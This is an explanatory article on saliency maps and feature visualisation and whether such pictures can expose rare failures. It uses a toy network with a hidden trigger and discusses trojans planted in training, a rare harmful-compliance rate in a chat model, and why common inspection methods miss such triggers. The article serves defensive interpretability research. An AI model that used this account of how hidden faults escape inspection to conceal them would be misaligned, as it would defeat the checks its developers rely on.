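# Visual explanations of neural networks and the rare failures they miss

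## What visual explanations show, and what counts as a rare failure

Visual explanations are pictures that researchers compute from a neural network to help people understand what it does. Some are heat maps laid over a photograph, with the brightest colours on the regions that mattered most for the network's answer. Others are synthetic images, often strange-looking, that produce a strong response in one chosen part of the network. Most are post-hoc, which means that researchers make them after training, without changing the network.

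People can use such pictures to find faults in a network before it goes into service. They look at a few dozen pictures, perhaps a few hundred, and then judge how the network will handle millions of inputs that nobody will ever inspect. How well the pictures support that judgment depends on the kind of picture, whether it matches the network's computation, and how rare the fault is.

### Classifiers, units and gradients

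Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier is a function that takes in an image as a list of numbers and outputs one score for each possible class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its list has about 150,000 numbers. A classifier for ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this work, outputs 1,000 scores, for classes such as "goose", "wallet" and "bullfrog". The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

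A stack of layers turns the pixels into scores. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up, and in many networks replaces any negative result with zero. One such sum is a neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and the grid of results is a channel. A "unit" can be a neuron, a channel or one of the output scores, and its activation is the value it takes for a given input.

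Training sets the weights. The developer runs labelled images through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores higher. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the result changes when that weight changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) kept the weights fixed and instead computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

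### Pictures of one input and pictures of one unit

Simonyan and colleagues used this gradient to make two kinds of picture. The first was a saliency map, also called a feature attribution, which scores each part of a single image by its importance for the output. The second was an early feature visualisation of a class score. To make one, the researcher starts from a blank or random image and changes it step by step until the chosen unit responds strongly. The result is supposed to describe the unit in general, not its response to a particular photograph.

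A simpler way to study a unit is to run a whole dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activations. These top-activating examples have the advantage of being real, but the search can only return what the dataset contains, a limit that Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) note in *Toward Transparent AI*, their survey of methods for studying the inside of networks. Real images also contain things that tend to appear together. If every boat in a collection floats on water, the top examples may leave it unclear whether the unit responds to boats or to water. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the synthetic approach, gives this as a main reason for optimising an image from scratch, which separates what causes the response from what merely accompanies the cause. However, the synthetic image may resemble nothing the network will ever receive.

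### Faithfulness and plausibility

A visual explanation can look convincing but misrepresent how the network works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a more concrete standard for saliency maps, which is that a faithful map identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

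A faithful visual explanation can look less sensible than a false one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's appearance. This classifier calls a husky in snow a wolf. A map that highlights the snow is faithful to that decision, though snow is a poor reason for calling an animal a wolf. A map that highlights the muzzle and ears would look far more sensible but would be false.

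The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is a small but real success for visual explanations, which exposed an implausible reason for the classifier's predictions. But two of the ten predictions the students saw were mistakes caused by the snow rule.

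People cannot tell whether a visual explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do a task without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. In early work on saliency maps, developers nevertheless compared methods largely by how clear the maps looked, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023).

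Researchers can instead test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by erasing the regions that a map marks as important and measuring how much the output changes. Such tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from the model somewhere, and a method may be faithful enough in one region of the input space but not in another. This matters for rare failures because a hundred faithful maps of ordinary photographs don't establish that the method is faithful on unusual ones.

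### Typical behaviour, rare failures and the worst case

A model's typical behaviour is what it does on most of the inputs it receives in use. Researchers usually summarise it with average accuracy on a test set. A rare failure is wrong or harmful behaviour that occurs on a small share of inputs, or only when an unusual feature is present.

A failure can be rare overall and still happen every time a particular condition is met. Suppose a classifier is wrong whenever a certain sticker appears in the picture, and the sticker appears in one picture in 10,000. The error rate is 100% on pictures with the sticker, but these errors affect only 0.01% of all pictures. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines a systematic failure as a much higher error rate on images that share some attribute than on images without it. This definition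 sets no minimum size for the group of images that share the attribute.

The worst case is the most harmful behaviour over some set of inputs, so the set must be specified. It might be the next billion inputs that users send, or every input that a determined attacker could construct. The second set is much larger, and if it includes everything in the first, its worst case is at least as bad.

For some applications, average performance hardly matters. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a self-driving car company that considers the harm of one accident caused by its car greater than the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company needs its car to cause fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, and a car that does well on almost every trip may cause accidents far more often than that.

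### Where the failing inputs are

Sometimes the failing inputs are already in the dataset and the average hides them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, whose tasks included detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for pneumothorax, so the network did worst on the untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. The overall figure still looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in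 the test set had a drain.

A radiologist found this by going through the network's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. The existing data was enough to show the failure once it was divided the right way. Finding the right division can be hard. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the patient information developers have.

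In other cases the failing inputs are absent from the dataset but turn up in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A developer who evaluates the model on a million prompts will probably never see this happen, but if users send ten billion, about a hundred of them will be prompts of this kind. Dividing up the evaluation set more cleverly would not help, and neither would any tool that only analyses that set. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, make this criticism of much of interpretability research, arguing that a method that depends on a dataset can describe only how the model handles the features in that dataset.

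Other failures arise only when someone deliberately causes them. An attacker may compute a tiny change to an image that flips the classifier's answer but is so specific that it would almost never occur by chance. Or the attacker may have planted a fault called a trojan during training and be the only person who knows which feature triggers it.

Inputs that occur by chance are not always distinct from inputs that someone searches for. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses an attack that rotates familiar objects in three dimensions until a classifier misidentifies them. The attacker uses the network's weights to find the bad pose. But objects end up at odd angles without an attacker, so the same pose could occur by accident.

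### How many inputs a person would have to see

If a fault appears on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n randomly drawn inputs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one failing input is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A realistic value for n is 50, since *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) used 50 random test images to compare pictures from normal and altered networks. If a network fails on one input in 10,000, the chance that 50 random inputs include a failing one is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 inputs, the point at which 0.9999ⁿ falls to 0.05. For any small failure rate p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p inputs.

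| Share of inputs with the fault | Chance that 50 random inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | about 3,000,000 |

By the same formula, if 50 random inputs show no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still nearly 6%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes this problem in a language model that sometimes wrote insecure code for comparing passwords or other secret tokens. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failure, so the researchers could not tell from them whether extra training had made the model any safer. Direct counting took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

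Finding a rare failure by random testing can take more trials than training did. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 trials. Random testing would need more than 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, and training had used fewer than that.

The arithmetic assumes that the sample comes from the same mix of inputs as the model will receive in use. If the dataset lacks the sticker, p within the dataset is zero and a sample of any size will miss it. The arithmetic also covers only whether the sample contains a failing input, which a person still has to notice.

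### Why pictures might do better than sampling

Can a picture made from ordinary inputs reveal a fault that those inputs do not trigger? If pictures could reveal a fault only by showing it in action, the same arithmetic would apply to them, and they would be a slow way to sample.

People had reasons to hope that visual explanations would reveal rare failures. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) observes that nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail at a complex task, and gives this as a reason to want explanations. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) criticizes the practice of learning how networks behave mainly by running them on huge numbers of examples, because this handles low-probability risks poorly. It mentions interpretability as one possible alternative, but expresses doubt that every model works in a way people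 can understand. Denain and Steinhardt make the case for visual explanations most directly. They argue that two networks with similar accuracy on a test set can behave very differently in use, and that pictures may provide information the outputs miss because they draw on activations and gradients inside the network.

A network has the same weights whatever image it is processing. If it has learnt to respond to a sticker, the weights responsible are still there when it classifies a goose without a sticker, so the evidence of the fault is somewhere in the network.

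That evidence is harder to show in a picture. In networks that replace negative values with zero, a unit whose sum is below zero passes no gradient back to the pixels. If the sticker detector's sum is below zero on the goose photograph, the detector contributes nothing to a plain gradient map of that photograph. A synthetic image is in principle more likely to show the sticker, since it need not start from any photograph. Somebody would still have to choose the right unit, and the optimisation would have to produce something a person could recognise as a sticker.

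## How saliency maps are computed

A saliency map is computed from one network, one input and one output score. Some methods use gradients, while others change parts of the input and record how the output changes. The meaning of a bright pixel therefore depends on the method.

A network with only two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

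f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. This network normally outputs x₁. The ReLU term is a fault that adds nothing until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.9 and then raises the output steeply. At an ordinary input such as (0.5, 0.2), the ReLU gives zero and the output is 0.5. At the trigger input (1, 1), the output is 1 + 10·0.1 = 2, twice the correct value. If the inputs are spread evenly over their range, the fault affects one input in 200.

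### The plain gradient

For a linear model, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that a linear function approximates it close to any particular image x₀:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

A saliency map displays w, the derivatives of the class score S with respect to the image's pixel values. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel.

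The brightest pixels are the ones the score is most sensitive to. In the two-input network, the gradient at (0.5, 0.2) is (1, 0). At (1, 1) the ReLU is active and adds 10 to both derivatives, so the gradient is (11, 10).

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because x is at least 1. Researchers call this saturation. Similarly, if a classifier already gives "goose" a probability near 1, a small change to the beak may barely affect its output.

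The user also has to decide how to colour the map. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so the picture may come out almost entirely black. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) recommends capping the values at the 99th percentile to prevent this.

### Gradient times input

A simple variation multiplies each derivative by the input value:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

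Multiplying a feature's value by its gradient gives a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box*. The product measures the feature's contribution to the output, whereas the gradient alone measures the output's sensitivity to the feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a formula for the value of two investments after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if someone has put $1,000 into the first and $10 into the second, the first contributes $1,050 to the final sum and the second only $100.

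The linear estimate can be badly wrong when the network's slope changes. At (1, 1), gradient times input gives the two-input network scores of (11, 10), which add up to 21, although the output is only 2. The estimate assumes that the slope at (1, 1) continues back to zero, but the network is that steep only near (1, 1).

Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar failure in a network trained to recognise DNA sequences that contained both the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the example they plotted, gradient times input missed GATA. Their method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

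### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The user first picks a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no signal, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

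Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores divide up the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, and they always add up to exactly that difference:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of the derivatives, each multiplied by its corresponding distance, so integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in the output.

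The two-input network outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Along the path from there to (0.5, 0.2), x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 0.7, so the gradient stays at (1, 0). The scores are 0.5·1 = 0.5 and 0.2·0 = 0, which add up to the change in output, 0.5.

On the way to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The ReLU stays off until 2α reaches 1.9, at α = 0.95. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first 95% of the line and (11, 10) for the last 5%. The average gradient for x₁ is 0.95·1 + 0.05·11 = 1.5, and for x₂ it is 0.05·10 = 0.5. The scores (1.5, 0.5) add up to 2, which again equals the change in output.

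A computer approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated it to within 5%, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up and to use more steps if they don't. With ten equal steps to (1, 1), only the last one falls where the ReLU is active. The scores are then (2, 1), which add up to 3 instead of 2, so the check reveals the error.

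The choice of baseline can hide important features, because any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, whatever its effect on the output. If a black sticker triggers a fault and the baseline is a black image, the sticker's pixels score zero even in pictures where the sticker causes the mistake. Gradient times input has the same problem when black is coded as zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

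Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find faults in two networks. The first sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, and it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In the second, a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the network's architecture, which made atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. The flaw affected molecules in general, so a single map was enough to raise suspicion.

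### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps usually look speckled. To investigate, Smilkov and colleagues added noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel as they increased it. The derivatives swung sharply even though the classifier's answer stayed correct. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

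M is the plain gradient map, n is the number of copies, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The result measures average sensitivity around the input.

The user chooses the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies n. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues suggest setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. They acknowledge that the speckle might reflect how the network makes its decisions, in which case smoothing would make the map more plausible but less faithful. Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, which *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies as one source of the speckle that remains after smoothing.

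The noise could in principle move an ordinary input into the region where a fault is active. For the two-input network at (0.5, 0.2), x₁ + x₂ would have to rise by more than 1.2. With 20% noise, that happens in about one noisy copy in 90,000, so a map made from 50 copies would almost certainly miss the fault.

### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU was active on the input. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) added the condition that the gradient arriving from above must also be positive, and set it to zero otherwise. This removes signals from neurons that lower the chosen unit's activation and makes the pictures much sharper.

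The output of guided backpropagation is not a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues note, so it does not measure sensitivity exactly. For the function x₁ − ReLU(x₂), with both inputs positive, the gradient is (1, −1) but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0). The map could likewise omit a sticker that made a classifier miss a goose by lowering the "goose" score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the method also fails a basic test of whether its maps depend on the trained weights.

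Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at a convolutional layer instead of going all the way to the pixels. Each channel k in the layer has a grid of activations Aᵏ. Grad-CAM first gives the channel a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y over the Z positions in the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative values with zero:

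map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The bright regions are those where the layer detected features that raise the class score. The user chooses the layer, usually the last convolutional one, because later layers respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects. The map from that layer is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide on a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. They enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and, for finer detail, multiply it by the output of guided backpropagation, which they call Guided Grad-CAM.

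Selvaraju and colleagues justify removing negative values partly because maps without this step were worse at locating the object. But a faithful map doesn't always locate the object. For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, a faithful map would highlight the snow.

### LIME and SHAP

Other methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. The simplest is occlusion, in which the user covers part of the image and records how much the score drops. Ancona and colleagues show that the result depends on the size of the covered patch. In their example, only the larger patches produced a map focused on the main subject.

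LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used in the wolf and husky experiment, covers many parts at once. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and makes a large number of copies in which a random selection of these patches is grey. After running the classifier on each copy, it fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output f from which patches are still visible. The fit minimises

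Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ lists its visible patches as ones and its grey patches as zeros, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The map then shows the patches with the largest positive weights in g. The user chooses the patches, the number of copies, how quickly π falls with distance, and how many patches to display.

LIME approximates the classifier's behaviour only around one image, and some behaviour cannot be expressed in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no patch can account for the label.

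SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and recording how much the output changes when feature i joins. Its SHAP value is the average of that change over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

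M is the number of features, S ranges over all sets of features without i, and v(S) is the expected output when the model has only the features in S. For the two-input network at (1, 1), with zero standing for a missing input, x₁ raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 1.5. x₂ raises the output by 0 or 1, so its value is 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, this is the only additive explanation in which the scores account for the whole output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. The exact calculation needs v for every set of features, or over a thousand trillion sets for 50 superpixels. Their approximation, Kernel SHAP, runs a LIME-style regression but gives a copy with s visible patches the weight (M − 1)/[C(M, s)·s·(M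 − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s patches from M. With these weights, the regression recovers the SHAP values.

An image classifier can't run with pixels missing, so the user has to fill them in. Common choices are a fixed baseline, values drawn from other images, or values that are likely given the visible pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that drawing values independently of the visible features and drawing them to fit those features give the same scores only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not.

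Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The game-theory rule gives each input half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

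### A correct map that leaves out the fault

The methods disagree about the two-input network at the trigger input, but they all give x₂ a score of zero at the ordinary one.

| Method | Scores at (0.5, 0.2) | Scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (11, 10) |
| Gradient times input | (0.5, 0) | (11, 10) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion, setting one input to 0 | (0.5, 0) | (2, 1) |
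| SHAP, with 0 for a missing input | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |

The map correctly assigns zero to x₂ at (0.5, 0.2), because when x₁ is 0.5, x₂ can take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the output. A researcher who tested the map by altering x₂ would find no error. But the map doesn't reveal the fault, because the only path from x₂ to the output runs through a ReLU that is off at this input. So a method can be faithful on ordinary inputs and still miss a rare failure.

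A map does reveal the fault at (1, 1), where every method gives x₂ a positive score. This is useful because the output alone would not show which input was responsible. But someone has to find a triggering input first. If a person looks at maps for 50 random inputs, the chance that at least one triggers this fault is 22%, the same as if they had checked the outputs instead.

A different baseline could reveal the fault. Integrated Gradients from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.2) gives roughly (−0.88, −0.62), so x₂ no longer scores zero. But the user would already have to know the trigger to choose that baseline on purpose. LIME has a similar limitation, as it can grey out parts of a photograph but can't add a sticker. SHAP could add one by filling gaps from other images, if one of them contains it.

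The example shows only that a correct map can miss a fault. But in a real network, a unit that detects a trigger may also respond weakly to ordinary images, and the maps for those images could then contain traces of the unit. Experiments would have to test whether people can spot these traces.

### Transformers and current use

Many newer image classifiers and nearly all large language models are transformers. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers update every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and the network recalculates those weights for each input.

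Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad need only derivatives, and LIME and SHAP need only outputs, so all five work on transformers without changes to their formulas. For text, the gradient methods work on the numerical vectors that represent the words. Grad-CAM needs a grid, which the user can make by putting the image tokens back in their original positions.

Attention weights can serve as a saliency map. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies the weights across layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the output. But a map of attention alone leaves out the other ways an input can influence the output, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017 about an older kind of network with attention.

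Another family adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share R among the units below in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here a is a unit's activation and w is the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the network's constant terms absorb. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input when ReLU is the network's only nonlinear operation.

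*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives two reasons why this accounting of relevance fails in transformers. The attention weights depend on the input, and layer normalisation rescales each token by its own mean and variance. Some transformer versions of LRP therefore treat the attention weights and the normalisation as constants. Another version, AttnLRP, also passes relevance back through the calculation of the attention weights.

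This choice could matter for a hidden trigger, such as a sticker that causes a mistake by drawing the network's attention to the wrong part of the picture. A method that holds attention constant would show which patches supplied the information, but not that the sticker had redirected attention to them. The method in *Playing the Network Backward* also holds attention constant. It scored 0.711 on a measure of how well the map picked out the object, and letting the gradient pass through the attention block lowered the score to 0.624. This supports holding attention constant for locating objects, but doesn't show which version would better expose such a sticker.

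The older methods remain in use. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compared new methods with guided backpropagation, LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, a variant of SHAP and two successors of Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients scored worse than a random map on selectivity, a measure of faithfulness (4.84 against 3.57, where lower is better). It did better than the random map on how much of the map fell on the object (0.554 against 0.425).

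Other tools also use attribution scores. *Playing the Network Backward* lists work that uses them to correct vision models that rely on spurious signals, steer the text a language model produces, and find which internal parts of a model carry out a task. Sarpong and Commey argue that a map has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

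## How pictures of a unit's preferred input are made

Researchers usually make feature visualisations by activation maximisation, in which they keep the network's weights fixed and search for the image that activates a chosen unit most strongly.

### Climbing the gradient

If a(x) is the unit's activation on the image x, the goal is

x* = argmax a(x)

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe the search as a series of small steps uphill:

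x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. A plain saliency map displays this kind of gradient, whereas activation maximisation adds it to the image and recomputes it. The search usually takes a thousand steps or more. It may stop at a local maximum, an image where no small change increases the unit's activation, even though some very different image would activate the unit more.

The starting point can determine whether the search finds a fault. In the earlier two-input network, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9), the fault affects one input in 200. From (0.5, 0.2) the gradient is (1, 0), so the search raises x₁ to its limit of 1, leaves x₂ at 0.2, and stops at an output of 1. But if x₂ starts above 0.9, the ReLU switches on as x₁ rises, and the search continues to the trigger input (1, 1), where the output is 2. One random start in ten has x₂ above 0.9, so 50 random starts find the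 fault with a probability of 99.5%, compared with 22% for checking 50 random inputs.

The choice of unit matters even more. If the researcher maximises the hidden sum x₁ + x₂ − 1.9 instead of the output, the gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so every starting point leads to the trigger. A real network has thousands or millions of such sums, and its images have far more than two dimensions, so these odds don't apply to it.

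Researchers usually make a picture for a channel by maximising its average activation. *Feature Visualization* recommends that a picture for a class maximise the class's score, not the probability the network computes from it. The probability of "goose" can rise because the scores for other classes have fallen, so an image that maximises it need not look much like a goose.

### Why the plain result looks like noise

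On a full-size image, this procedure mostly produces fine speckle. The objective depends only on activation, so nothing pushes neighbouring pixels towards similar values. Tiny changes across many pixels can also add up to a large change in activation. Suppose a unit sums 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.01 in size. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the sum raises the activation by 150,000 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 15, though a person would barely see the difference.

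The network's structure also contributes to the speckle. Many convolutional networks shrink the image between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values, and both operations leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* calls this an important part of the cause but says nobody fully understands the speckle. It seems closely related to the tiny changes attackers use to fool classifiers.

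The picture is accurate in that the unit does respond strongly to the speckle, but it shows little about how the unit responds to photographs. Researchers therefore restrict the search, and each restriction affects the picture in a different way.

### What the remedies add

The oldest remedy subtracts a penalty for unnatural images:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R might be the total difference between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both discourage real edges along with the noise, so some of the softness in the picture comes from the penalty or the blurring. If a fault's trigger were a fine grid, the penalty would make the grid less likely to appear in the picture.

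Another remedy is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels followed by further shifts of up to 8, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. This works well against speckle, but it also favours features that tolerate movement, so a trigger that works only at one exact position might never appear.

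A third approach changes how the search represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to stripes one pixel wide, and the Fourier transform F converts an image into the strengths and positions of these waves. The researcher optimises the list of waves z instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

The weights w make broad waves change faster than fine ones. Any image is still possible, so the best image stays the same, but a search with a limited number of steps may end at a different, smoother image than it would without them. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also affects which image it reaches.

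Optimising in Fourier space worked well on older networks but less well on newer ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the resulting pictures for an image transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, splits each wave into its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, which sets where the crests fall. It fixes the magnitudes r at their average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases φ:

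x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

The balance of coarse and fine detail in a MACO picture therefore comes from ImageNet. The network influences only the arrangement.

Making the pictures more realistic lowers the activation they reach. With all its restrictions, MACO reached a class score of about 5 on one transformer. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and the noise that MACO applies at each step, the score rose to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs. A published picture therefore shows the maximum only among the images its method allows. They also acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural balance of detail to reveal some properties of a network, including its reliance on spurious features.

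An image generator restricts the search more tightly. The researcher first trains a second network to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic photograph, then searches over those lists. The results can look very good, but it is hard to tell which details reflect the unit and which are what the generator tends to produce. The search also can't find a particular sticker if the generator can't produce it.

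Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the activations of real images instead of maximising activation. They choose about 50 real images, such as photographs of the class or image patches that strongly activate the unit, and record how each channel's activations are distributed over them. They then optimise a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. For units inside the network, they also weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, using layer-wise relevance propagation, so that background grass doesn't appear in a picture made for a unit that detects beaks.

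VITAL pictures are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the intended class in 67% of the VITAL pictures for one network, compared with 13% for MACO and 7% for the Fourier method. But the pictures depend heavily on the chosen photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47%. The network being explained had not changed, and it still assigned more than 99% of the pictures to the intended class. A person comparing the two sets of pictures could easily have concluded that the network was different.

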